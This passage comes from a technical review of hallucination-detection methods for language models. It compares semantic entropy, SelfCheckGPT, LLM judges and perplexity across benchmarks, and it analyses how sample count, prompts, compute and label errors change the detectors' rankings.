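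Using another model's samples can help or hurt. If Gemma misreads a passage the same way every time, its own samples will agree, but Claude may read the passage correctly and expose the error. The detector then works much like an LLM judge, because Claude is the better reader. But Claude may also leave out a correct detail that Llama included, and the detector will count that against Llama. Long answers to web-search questions contain many details that another model could omit, which may be part of why SelfCheckGPT flags so much of RAGTruth. It can't be the whole explanation, because other models also wrote the Dolly answers, and SelfCheckGPT does about as well as the judge on those.

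Tests of ReDeEP, a detector that uses a Llama model's internal state as it processes the document and the answer, give some idea of how much worse a detector does when it uses a different model from the one that wrote the answer. On RAGTruth, the version built on Llama 2 13B had an AUROC of 0.80 on that model's own answers and 0.73 on answers by all six models. For Llama 2 7B the difference was only 0.01. None of these experiments reran SelfCheckGPT with samples from the original models, so its score of 0.34 is weak evidence of how well a model's own samples would detect the errors in RAGTruth.

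### Hallucinations written on request

On HaluEval, SelfCheckGPT beats the judge, and the trained Mistral model reaches an F1 of 0.996. The same training method reaches only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers using vectors from an inference model, HaluEval's false answers were separate from the correct ones, while natural hallucinations were mixed with faithful answers. A trained detector can therefore do well on HaluEval by recognising a style of writing.

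HaluEval also favors sampling agreement because GPT-3.5 wrote its false answers on request. GPT-3.5 might well have answered the same questions correctly if it hadn't been asked for a mistake. In that case, ordinary samples from GPT-3.5 or another model will contradict the false answer. Consistent errors, which sampling agreement cannot catch, will be rare in such a dataset. A win for sampling agreement on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that it would also win on errors that models make on their own.

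### Long documents

All the detectors had a lower F1 on TRIVIA+ answers with documents of more than 5,000 characters. But long documents also had fewer hallucinations, which lowers the F1 of flagging every answer:

| Document length | Share of hallucinations | Flag every answer | SelfCheckGPT, Claude | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 40% | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 37% | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
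| Over 5,000 | 28% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that every detector degrades sharply on long documents. This seems right for SelfCheckGPT, whose F1 lead over flagging everything shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07. The judge's lead grows from 0.14 to 0.19, so its lower F1 may reflect the smaller share of hallucinations in the long-document answers. The table gives shares for the whole dataset, and the shares in the test answers may differ a little, but the contrast between the two detectors is large. For long patient records, this is a reason to prefer a judge that reads the document.

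ReDeEP can run out of memory on long texts because it stores the model's full attention matrices, whose size grows with the square of the text's length. In the TRIVIA+ test, 14% to 22% of the answers needed more than the 95 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics card.

### When the evidence has to be found

If no document comes with the question, an evidence checker can fail through a poor search as well as by misreading the evidence. Two well-known systems for this task, FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024), began as ways to grade models. FActScore, the usual labelling procedure in the biography tests, scores a text by the share of its claims that the source supports, so a biography with 18 supported claims out of 25 scores 0.72. SAFE looks for evidence with a search engine instead of relying on one fixed source.

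In *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the evidence checkers SAFE, FacTool and FIRE alongside perplexity, length-normalized entropy, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. Their system, LEAP, trains a small model to plan how it will verify each claim. They report that it outperformed the existing methods on HaluEval, MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) and XTRUST, which LEAP had not seen in training.

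This design could show little about sampling, however the other detectors ranked. HaluEval pairs a correct answer with a planted false one for each question. The original semantic entropy does not use the given answer, so it would score both the same and do no better than chance at telling them apart. LEAP has a calculator, a program interpreter and a search engine, and on exam questions the first two may matter more than documents do. If so, part of any advantage for LEAP would come from calculation.

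*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors, including sampling agreement and a search-based checker. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from each of TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science), for 600 answers in all. The detectors based on sampling drew five samples. The search-based checker split each answer into claims, retrieved five passages for each claim, and took the highest value of entailment probability times relevance. Across all answers, self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, followed by a sampling-agreement score called self-consistency, at 0.638. The search-based checker came last, at 0.454.

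The search-based checker came last, with a score worse than guessing, only because Cherif reversed its scores after seeing the results. He found that semantic entropy, the LLM judge and the search-based checker tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers, so he reversed all three. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so the checker's original AUROC was 0.546. That put it fourth, ahead of the judge at 0.490 and semantic entropy at 0.473. A user without labelled answers would not know which scores to reverse.

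Combining the three question sets causes a larger problem. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of the Natural Questions and only 2.5% of the multiple-choice ARC questions. In total, they gave 339 wrong answers and 261 correct ones, 195 of them from ARC. The AUROC is calculated from pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, and in about 74% of these pairs the wrong answer is to an open question and the correct one is to a multiple-choice question. A detector could get most of those pairs right just by giving lower scores to multiple-choice answers.

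The results for the separate datasets are quite different. On Natural Questions, the reversed search-based checker scores 0.61, compared with 0.64 for self-consistency and 0.56 for self-evaluation. On TruthfulQA, it scores 0.62, compared with 0.68 for self-consistency and 0.71 for self-evaluation. The checker is close to the other methods on both datasets only in its reversed form. Before the reversal, it did worse than chance. The ARC comparison depends on five wrong answers, all from one model.

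The checker seems to have malfunctioned. Before the reversal, it gave nearly every answer a hallucination score of about 0.94, which by its formula means an average support of only 0.06, although 97.5% of the ARC answers were correct. Bad retrieval or poorly extracted claims could cause this, and in either case the result would not show that a working search fails to help.

*HalluScan* also contradicts itself. The abstract reports an AUROC of 0.66 for the search-based checker and 0.88 for the inference classifier, but the results section reports 0.584 for the classifier. Cherif defines self-evaluation as the model's rating of its own claims, but later attributes the method's success to similarity measures that capture variation among responses. If the second description is right, the winning detector was another form of sampling agreement. The paper is a useful warning to check a detector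 on labelled answers before using it, but its ranking of search against sampling is unreliable.

### Why retrieval is often missing from the tables

Many comparisons deliberately leave out evidence checking because they are meant for users who have no suitable documents or for whom searching for every claim is impractical. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) compares only detectors that use no external sources. Its detector, ConFactCheck, picks out names, dates and similar details in an answer, asks a model a question about each, and checks whether the replies match. It beats the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT in three of eight cases, ties in one and loses in four, including both tests on GPT-3's biographies. In those two tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answered the questions about GPT-3's text, so these tests too partly measured agreement with a different model.

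Another reason is that evidence checking often supplies the correctness labels, as it did in the biography experiments of Bouchard and colleagues. Suppose a judge $J$ gives a probability $J(c,D)$ that document $D$ supports claim $c$, and $c$ is labeled false when this probability falls below a threshold. A detector that scores claims by $1-J(c,D)$, with the same judge and document, then has an AUROC of 1 by construction, even if the judge's labels are wrong for half the documents.

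Changing the judge or the prompt reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. If 50 true claims in a set of 1,000 are missing from the Wikipedia articles, the labelling function will mark them as false. An evidence checker that reads the same articles will also flag them, and will be scored as correct. The model may well repeat these claims in every sample because it learned them elsewhere, and sampling agreement will then be scored as wrong for rating them as safe. Evidence checking would score higher on these claims even though it was wrong to flag them.

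Labels from people who can consult other sources would make the comparison fairer. Reference answers written in advance, as in TriviaQA, also avoid the direct circularity, although a search engine might find a copy of the benchmark with its answers.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is still the test in *SelfCheckGPT* where Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening of the real Wikipedia article. This brought the scores closer to the human labels. But the annotators probably consulted the same articles, and the detector was given the right article and didn't have to search for it. The gain therefore shows how much a good document can add, and a search-based detector would lose some of it whenever it retrieved the wrong page.

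## Experiments on the number of samples, the prompt and the cost

Studies of the same detector usually differ in several settings at once, such as the number of samples, the temperature and the wording of the prompt. A few experiments change one setting at a time on the same questions, which shows how much of a detector's lead comes from the set-up.

### How many samples

Sampling agreement can only detect doubt if at least one sample differs from the rest. Suppose a model gives probability $p$ to one answer and $1-p$ to another. The chance that all $K$ samples agree is

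$$p^K+(1-p)^K.$$

If a model gives one answer with probability $p=0.8$ and a single alternative otherwise, the chance that all samples agree is 68% for two samples, 33% for five, 11% for ten and 1% for twenty, so the early samples reveal most of the uncertainty. More samples hardly help detect consistent errors, because at $p=0.99$ ten samples still all agree 90% of the time.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured the effect on three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They drew ten samples per question on 17 tasks, mostly multiple-choice exams, and computed AUROC from random subsets of those samples. Their form of sampling agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. For verbalized confidence, they averaged the confidences that came with that answer. They also tested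 the average of the two scores:

| Detector | Tasks | 1 sample | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | Maths | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Science | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Humanities | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Verbalized confidence | Maths | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Science | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Humanities | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
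| Average of both | Maths | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| | Science | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| | Humanities | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

Agreement gains about 0.06 between two and five samples and another 0.02 to 0.03 between five and eight, so it has not clearly levelled off. Verbalized confidence gains less than 0.005 after five samples, except in maths.

Agreement starts low partly because two samples allow only two scores, 1 if they match and 0.5 if they don't, so many pairs of a wrong and a correct answer tie. More samples break some of these ties.

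Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake verbalized confidence within eight samples. This holds on average, but with eight samples agreement scores higher on four of the 17 tasks: competition maths, physics, engineering and law. The lead is under 0.01 in physics and engineering, and the competition maths set has only 60 problems. In law, agreement scores 0.668 and verbalized confidence 0.594.

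Two features of the design make these curves harder to interpret. The answer under test is the most common one among the samples, so adding samples can change the answer and its correctness label as well as its score. The subsets of eight overlap heavily because they come from a pool of only ten, so the published margins understate how much the results would vary with fresh samples.

Semantic entropy is also hard to estimate from a few samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) compares several estimators at two and five samples. A Bayesian estimator mostly beats or ties with the others, and its advantage is larger with fewer samples. The paper also tests giving harder questions more samples and easier ones fewer, while keeping the average number the same. It reports that this approach beats detectors that aren't based on semantic entropy, at every budget on Llama 2 and Llama 3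 and from three samples upwards on Mistral.

### Temperature and the grouping of answers

Temperature $T$ changes the probability of each possible next token from $p_i$ to $p_i^{1/T}/\sum_j p_j^{1/T}$. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns a split of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06, and the chance that ten samples all agree rises from 11% to 55%. *HACK* (2025) likewise reports that semantic entropy rates more of Mistral models' hallucinations as certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

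A low temperature makes the samples more uniform for correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it does not make the ranking worse. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found no consistent gain in AUROC. The clear optimum at 0.5 that Kuhn and colleagues found on OPT may therefore not apply to newer models.

The method of grouping answers can matter much more. In their main tests, Pawar and colleagues drew ten samples per question from GPT-5.4, or twenty when the task was to read a handwritten cheque. They converted each sample to a vector with an embedding model and grouped samples whose vectors were similar enough. They also computed a von Neumann entropy, which uses the similarities directly instead of groups.

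Dropping the groups, with the same samples and labels, raised AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750 on financial summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on cheques. The gains on the other five question sets were between 0 and 0.07. Judging by the 0.500, the samples for each cheque all fell into one group, perhaps because two amounts that differ by a digit have very similar vectors. With GPT-4.1 mini, the score without groups was only 0.468 on the summaries and 0.581 on the cheques, so the benefit also depends on the model.

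In the paper's analysis of failures, all the samples formed a single group for 39% to 99% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, with the highest share on the financial summaries. Some of these were probably not consistent errors, because the samples differed in ways that the grouping missed.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested detectors with two kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and the question, while their few-shot prompt adds five worked examples. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia passages), with ten samples at temperature 1. With GPT-4o mini as the labelling function, the average AUROCs were:

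| Detector | Llama, zero-shot | Llama, few-shot | Mistral, zero-shot | Mistral, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.579 | 0.645 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |

On Llama, semantic entropy's lead over length-normalized entropy shrinks from 0.143 with a zero-shot prompt to 0.014 with a few-shot prompt. Perplexity goes from 0.035 behind semantic entropy to 0.011 ahead of it. Grouping by meaning therefore has a clear advantage on Llama only with the zero-shot prompt, and the few-shot results are nearly tied. On Mistral, semantic entropy wins with both prompts.

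The examples probably help by making the answers more similar in length and form. Without them, a model may give a bare name in one sample and a paragraph in the next. Length-normalized entropy counts this variation as uncertainty, while semantic entropy can group the two samples. But the examples also change which questions the model gets right, so the experiment does not isolate their effect on the detectors.

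### Why two papers disagree about semantic entropy

With the zero-shot prompt, semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averages 0.760 in the tests of Janiak and colleagues. Li and colleagues report only 0.625 for question answering with the same model. The first average covers three question sets and the second covers eight, but the gap is almost as large on TriviaQA, which both include. The scores there are 0.832 and 0.709, a gap of about 0.12 compared with 0.135 between the averages. Each test has roughly 2,000 questions or more, so the gap is also too large to be chance.

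Perplexity scores 0.910 on the TriviaQA answers of Li and colleagues and 0.789 on those of Janiak and colleagues, so Li and colleagues' questions and labels do not make detection harder in general. Semantic entropy leads perplexity by 0.04 in Janiak and colleagues' paper but trails it by 0.20 in Li and colleagues' paper.

Several differences in set-up remain:

| Setting | Janiak and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Evidence that it matters |
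|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Ten | Five | Indirect, from tests of another form of agreement |
| Prompt | Asks for a short answer | No general request for brevity | Partial: a test of added examples |
| Range of tokens sampled | Only the temperature is given | Likeliest tokens that together reach 90% | None |
| Inference classifier | Not named | RoBERTa in place of DeBERTa | None |
| Weight of each sample | Not stated | Its share of the total likelihood | None |
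| Refusals to answer | Count as errors | Dropped | None |

Del and colleagues' agreement score improved by 0.02 to 0.03 when they used eight samples instead of five. If semantic entropy behaves similarly on TriviaQA, the extra samples would explain perhaps a quarter of the gap. Adding five examples to the prompt improved semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA by only 0.017, but improved length-normalized entropy's score by 0.193. Neither team tested the effect of asking for short answers.

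The other explanations are guesses. The weights are a plausible cause because a long answer usually has a far lower likelihood than a short one. Suppose one sample is "1924", with a log-likelihood of −1, and another is a full sentence that gives 1928, with a log-likelihood of −8. The short answer gets 99.9% of the weight, so the entropy is 0.007 nats even though the samples disagree, while the discrete version would give 0.69 nats.

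Li and colleagues switched to RoBERTa because DeBERTa would not run in their software environment. They also used the same RoBERTa classifier in their inference variant of SelfCheckGPT, which scored 0.920 on the same five samples. The samples and the classifier therefore provide plenty of useful information. But SelfCheckGPT checks whether samples contradict the main answer, while semantic entropy requires samples to entail each other, so RoBERTa could still be worse at the second task.

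With the same procedure, semantic entropy scored 0.791 on TriviaQA for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All five detectors that use only the samples scored 0.07 to 0.10 lower on the 8B model than on the 3B model. Perplexity, self-evaluation, verbalized confidence and the two SelfCheckGPT variants, which use the main answer, all scored higher on the 8B model. The number of samples, the classifier and the formula were the same for both models, so they can't explain the 8B model's low score unless what the models wrote also differed in some way.

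One possibility is that the 8B model's main answers often differ from its samples. Janiak and colleagues generated main answers at a temperature of 0.1, but Li and colleagues do not give a temperature for theirs. If a main answer is drawn at random, it may be right or wrong by chance, and a score for the question would be the same either way. Rescoring the stored samples with the discrete formula would test the effect of the weights and take little compute. Drawing five more samples per question would test the effect of the sample count.

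### What sampling costs

Li and colleagues also timed their detectors on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using one graphics card and up to 100 questions from each of four datasets (school science, conversation, maths and programming). The last column of the table below shows the average of the benchmark's full test results for the same model and datasets, because the timing run was too small to rank detectors reliably.

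| Detector | Extra tokens per answer | Seconds per 100 answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 0.673 |
| Verbalized confidence | 3.2 | 10.9 | 0.541 |
| Self-evaluation | 68.3 | 173.9 | 0.658 |
| Sequence entropy ("LN-Entropy") | 224.3 | 435.3 | 0.701 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference variant | 224.3 | 441.1 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 224.3 | 443.8 | 0.585 |

Generating the samples takes almost all the time. Semantic entropy takes only 8.5 seconds longer than sequence entropy, which doesn't group the samples. The paper lists SAR at 5.1 seconds even though it uses the same five samples, so that time probably excludes sampling. With sampling included, SAR should take around 440 seconds.

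The reported times appear to exclude generating the main answer, which the user needs anyway. On those times, sampling takes about 100 times as long as perplexity. Generating one sample for each of 100 questions takes about 87 seconds, and the main answers should take a similar time. Including them brings the totals to about 92 seconds for perplexity and 531 for semantic entropy, a ratio of about six. With the extra time, sequence entropy has an AUROC 0.03 higher than perplexity's, and semantic entropy has one 0.09 lower.

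### Cheaper substitutes

Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that the probability of one greedy answer, produced by always taking the likeliest next token, can replace sampling. Entropy comes from scoring answers by the logarithm of their probability, and estimating it requires several samples. With a zero-one score, which only distinguishes a match from a miss, the uncertainty becomes

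$$1-\max_y P(y\mid x).$$

This score depends only on the most likely answer, and greedy decoding usually finds that answer or one close to it. Like other token-probability scores, it still mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts.

Perplexity is closely related to this score but is normalized for length. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it outperforms semantic entropy in the tests of Li and colleagues and in the few-shot tests of Janiak and colleagues. On Mistral, it scores about 0.09 lower than semantic entropy even with examples in the prompt. A single answer's probability can therefore match sampling on some models but not all.

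Another option is to learn to predict semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes for this in 2024. According to *ShED-HD* (2025), these probes use the hidden states of one answer to predict whether its semantic entropy would be high or low. Experimenters need multiple samples only to train the probe. But there is no reason to expect a probe trained this way to flag consistent errors, since their semantic entropy is low. The benchmark of Li and colleagues includes a probe with the same name, but the main version of that probe is trained on correctness labels, so its accuracy is not evidence for the original method.

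*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the samples but generates them faster. Samples often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". Its Decoding Memory Pipeline stores the model's computations for earlier samples and reuses them while a new sample begins the same way. This step does not change the distribution of samples. A second step, annealed decoding, lowers the temperature for tokens that seem unimportant to the answer, so that more samples share the same wording.

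With Llama 2 7B Chat, more than 70% of the pairs of samples shared a beginning, and the shared part made up more than 25% of the words. Skipping a quarter of the work would make generation only 1.33 times as fast. The paper's speed-up of "up to 3x" therefore requires much more repetition, and annealing creates some of it by changing the samples. Gao and colleagues report no loss of AUROC. At three times the speed, ten samples would still take about as long as three ordinary ones.

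### Which detector wins at equal compute

Comparing perplexity with five samples does not answer this question, because perplexity leaves most of the token budget unused. A fair test would use the remaining tokens too. For example, with the tokens needed for five samples, Li and colleagues could have run self-evaluation three times and averaged the results.

Del and colleagues come closest to comparing the methods at equal compute. Their models state a confidence along with each answer, so verbalized confidence and agreement take almost the same compute for a given number of samples. Verbalized confidence does better on average at every number of samples they compared. Outside maths, one sample with a stated confidence is about as good as the agreement among five samples (0.738 against 0.732 in science, and 0.685 against 0.693 in the humanities).

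Averaging agreement and stated confidence works even better. Two samples scored this way beat eight samples scored by either signal alone on all three averages. With two samples, a disagreement lowers the combined score by 0.25, as much as a drop of 0.5 in stated confidence. So if all stated confidences are above 0.5, every question on which the samples agree ranks above every question on which they differ, and stated confidence determines the order within each group.

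The team also compared long and short reasoning in one model, gpt-oss-20b, with matched token budgets. Agreement was a much weaker detector with long reasoning in maths, physics and psychology, while verbalized confidence remained strong. For reasoning models, generating many long samples only to measure their agreement looks like a poor use of compute.

Pawar and colleagues also compare detectors on the same samples, this time using token probabilities. Their TopK score averages token entropy across the samples and adds a measure of how much confidence varies between them. On GPT-5.4, it beats standard semantic entropy on all seven question sets, by 0.007 to 0.312. The sets have only 30 to 200 questions, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence that TopK is better.

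Neither study compares perplexity, self-evaluation and semantic entropy using the same number of tokens or the same running time. The best evidence at equal compute is therefore about agreement and stated confidence. It comes from open reasoning models answering mostly multiple-choice questions, where it is trivial to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

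## How wrong correctness labels change the ranking

Every AUROC reported so far depends on labels that contain mistakes. Several teams have changed only the labelling function, keeping the answers and the detectors' scores fixed, and the ranking of the detectors often changed. The size of the effect depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones.

### Errors unrelated to the detector

Let $A$ be a detector's AUROC with perfect labels. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers labelled "wrong" are really correct, and a share $b$ of those labelled "correct" are really wrong. The measured AUROC compares one answer from each group, so there are four kinds of pair:

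| Answer labelled "wrong" is really | Answer labelled "correct" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| correct | correct | $a(1-b)$ | $1/2$ |
| wrong | wrong | $(1-a)b$ | $1/2$ |
| correct | wrong | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

The two chances of one half hold only if mislabelled answers get the same scores, on average, as other answers of their true kind. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

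$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(1-a-b)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $a=b=0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.70. The better detector stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, so experimenters need more questions to confirm it.

For labels that flip at random with probability $p$, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) give the formula $A(1-2p)+p$ in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. This is the formula above with $a=b=p$. Random flips make $a$ and $b$ equal only when correct and wrong answers are equally common, but strong models make few mistakes. For example, if 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong, about the number that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong on BigMath, flipping 2% of the labels adds about 19 correct answers to the 59 wrong ones still labelled "wrong", so 24% of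 that group is mislabelled. A labelling function that is 98% accurate can therefore lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.73, whereas the formula with $p=0.02$ would give 0.79.

### Errors that share a cause with the score

In the AUROC example, three correct answers scored 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong ones scored 0.5 and 0.9. The AUROC was 0.83 because the correct answer at 0.6 scored higher than the wrong one at 0.5. If the detector gave that correct answer a high score because it is long, and the labelling function mistakenly marks it wrong for the same reason, the "wrong" group becomes 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. All six pairs are then in the right order, so the labelling mistake raises the AUROC to a perfect 1.

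The AUROC would have been 0.67 if the mislabelled answer had been the one at 0.3, and 0.50 if it had been the one at 0.1. The three possible results average 0.72, which is what the formula gives for $a=1/3$ and $b=0$. Random errors lower the AUROC on average, but this one raised it because it fell on the answer that the detector had already ranked wrongly.

A second detector in this example ignores length. It gives the long correct answer 0.1, the other correct answers 0.2 and 0.3, and the wrong ones 0.5 and 0.9. Its AUROC is 1 with true labels but 0.67 with the length-biased labels, because its lowest score goes to an answer that now counts as wrong. The ranking of the two detectors has reversed, although neither detector's scores changed.

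Length bias breaks the assumption behind the second row of the four kinds of pair, because a correct answer marked wrong for its length will outscore most other correct answers on any detector that penalizes length. Ielanskyi and colleagues also print a formula for errors that depend on the answer, but it still uses one-half for these pairs. For the five answers with the biased label, the formula gives 0.83, while counting pairs gives 1. The formula therefore leaves out the part of the bias that has the most effect here.

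The formula for unrelated errors implies that they can only pull an AUROC towards 0.5, as long as $a+b$ is below 1. So if a detector scores clearly higher with poor labels than with good ones, it probably shares a bias with the poor labels.

### Seven labelling functions on the same answers

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested this on real answers in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They scored eight detectors on four models and four question-answering datasets, changing only the labelling function. The seven functions included word overlap, vector similarity and LLM judges. The detectors included sequence probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes, with answer length as a baseline. Four people also judged each of 450 answers.

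The order of the detectors changed with the labelling function. Sequence probability, perplexity and the probes changed position most. Answer length did about as well as the real detectors under most of the word-overlap and vector-similarity labels, but came last when the labels came from an LLM judge (Qwen2.5 72B with the prompt from Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* paper).

The reason lies in how ROUGE-L is usually computed. If the reference answer is one word and the model's answer contains it among $n$ words, the usual ROUGE-L score is

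$$\frac{2}{n+1}.$$

When the reference answer is one word, a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 accepts correct answers of up to five words. A cut-off of 0.5 allows three words and a cut-off of 0.1 allows nineteen. Sequence probability also falls with every extra token, so detectors based on it and labels based on ROUGE-L both tend to mark long answers as wrong, even when they are correct. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this shared bias inflated the ranking of sequence probability in a 2023 paper on the LM-Polygraph package.

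The best cut-off also varied with the dataset and the wordiness of the answers. With a badly chosen cut-off, some functions gave nearly every answer the same label and agreed with the human verdicts no more than expected by chance.

The prompted judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another, agreed best with people. ROUGE-L recall came next. It measures the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer, and the cut-off required all of them. Length does not reduce recall, so "The first Winter Games took place in 1924" scores 1 against the reference "1924", but so does an answer that lists 1924, 1928 and 1932. These three functions also gave more similar rankings of the detectors than the others did. That agreement counts in favour of the main benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues, which uses AlignScore as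 its quality measure for most question sets.

Wrong labels can also affect probes during training, because probes learn from correctness labels. Santilli and colleagues, for example, trained one probe on the judge's labels and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall. A probe can learn to predict its labelling function's mistakes, and if the same function grades the test, those predictions count as successes. A probe's lead over sampling agreement is therefore more convincing when its training and test labels come from different sources.

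### Choosing the labels to suit a detector

A researcher who wants one detector to do well could try several labelling functions and report the most favourable. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this would help. For each detector, they searched for the function and settings that put it among the top three most often across their question-answering tests. As a reference, they used the average over several LLM judges. The table gives the share of tests in which each detector was in the top three:

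| Detector | Reference labels | Most favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| SAR, sentence-level part | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| P(True) | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Length of the answer | 0.31 | 0.56 |

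Scores based on a single answer's token probabilities gain the most. With favorable labels, the probability of the greedy answer reaches the top three more often than length-normalized semantic entropy does under any labels in the search. Three members of the team had argued elsewhere that this probability can replace sampling, so they are warning about a detector they had an interest in.

Part of the gain would appear even if no labelling function were systematically biased, because the best of many noisy results tends to overstate a detector's performance. A researcher who picked the most favourable labels would benefit from both the bias and the noise, whether or not they meant to mislead. The gain from the search is also a rough measure of robustness. Length-normalized semantic entropy was the strongest detector under the reference labels and gained only 0.10 from the search, so its score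 depends less on the choice of labels.

An LLM judge's verdict on the same answer can change with the prompt, the choice of model, or a rerun. In the bootstrap tests, which recompute a result from many random selections of judges, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04 with a single judge. Many leads in published comparisons are smaller than that. However, some of this variation raises or lowers all detectors' scores together, so the difference between two detectors can be steadier than either score.

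The proposed remedy is to compute the AUROC separately with the labels of $K$ judges, varying both the model and the prompt, and average the results:

$$\overline{\text{AUROC}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{AUROC}_k.$$

Averaging four judges cuts the standard deviation by about half, as expected if their errors are independent, since the standard deviation of an average over $K$ judges shrinks with the square root of $K$. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the judges make. If every judge rejects a true answer because the reference is outdated, the average will reject it too, and the spread between judges will not reveal the error.

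Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore also recommend tasks where a program can check the answer exactly, such as code, mathematics and texts that must follow set rules. Another suggestion is to drop correctness labels and test whether a detector's score rises when the question is distorted or comes from an unfamiliar source. The experimenter then knows for certain which questions should score higher. But detecting an odd question differs from detecting a false answer, and the test would miss consistent errors on ordinary questions.

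### From ROUGE to an LLM judge

*The Illusion of Progress*, where Janiak and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt, also gives the most detailed figures for a change of labels. The team scored the same Llama and Mistral answers with ROUGE-L labels, using a cut-off of 0.3, and again with labels from GPT-4o mini. Two of the detectors read hidden states. Eigenscore measures how widely the states of several samples spread, and effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of states occupies. With the zero-shot prompt, the AUROCs averaged over three datasets were:

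| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

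(For Mistral's perplexity with the judge, another table in the paper gives 0.579, but the three datasets average 0.570.)

With ROUGE labels, effective rank narrowly leads the detectors on Llama, and Eigenscore leads on Mistral, but predicting hallucinations from answer length alone works better than any detector on both models. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy leads the detectors on both models, and its lead on Llama is clear.

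Mistral's answers on TriviaQA show why ROUGE has so much influence here. ROUGE labels only 29.0% of them correct, while the judge labels 64.8% correct. The prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, but the models often wrote more, which can lower a correct answer's ROUGE score. ROUGE can also label wrong answers correct. For example, "23 episodes" shares half its words with the reference "24 episodes", so it passes the cut-off of 0.3.

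The team also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length without changing the facts. After four repetitions, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open. Repetition alone can turn a correct label into a wrong one. A three-word answer that contains the one-word reference scores 0.5, and writing it twice lowers the score to 0.29.

The theoretical check supports the team's main criticism. Errors in the ROUGE labels that were unrelated to the detectors' scores would have pulled the results towards 0.5, yet on Mistral's NQ-Open answers length scores 0.934 under ROUGE and only 0.634 under the judge. Length, Eigenscore and effective rank must share some bias with ROUGE. Semantic entropy changes much less on Llama, but on Mistral's NQ-Open answers it still falls from 0.836 under ROUGE to 0.729 under the judge.

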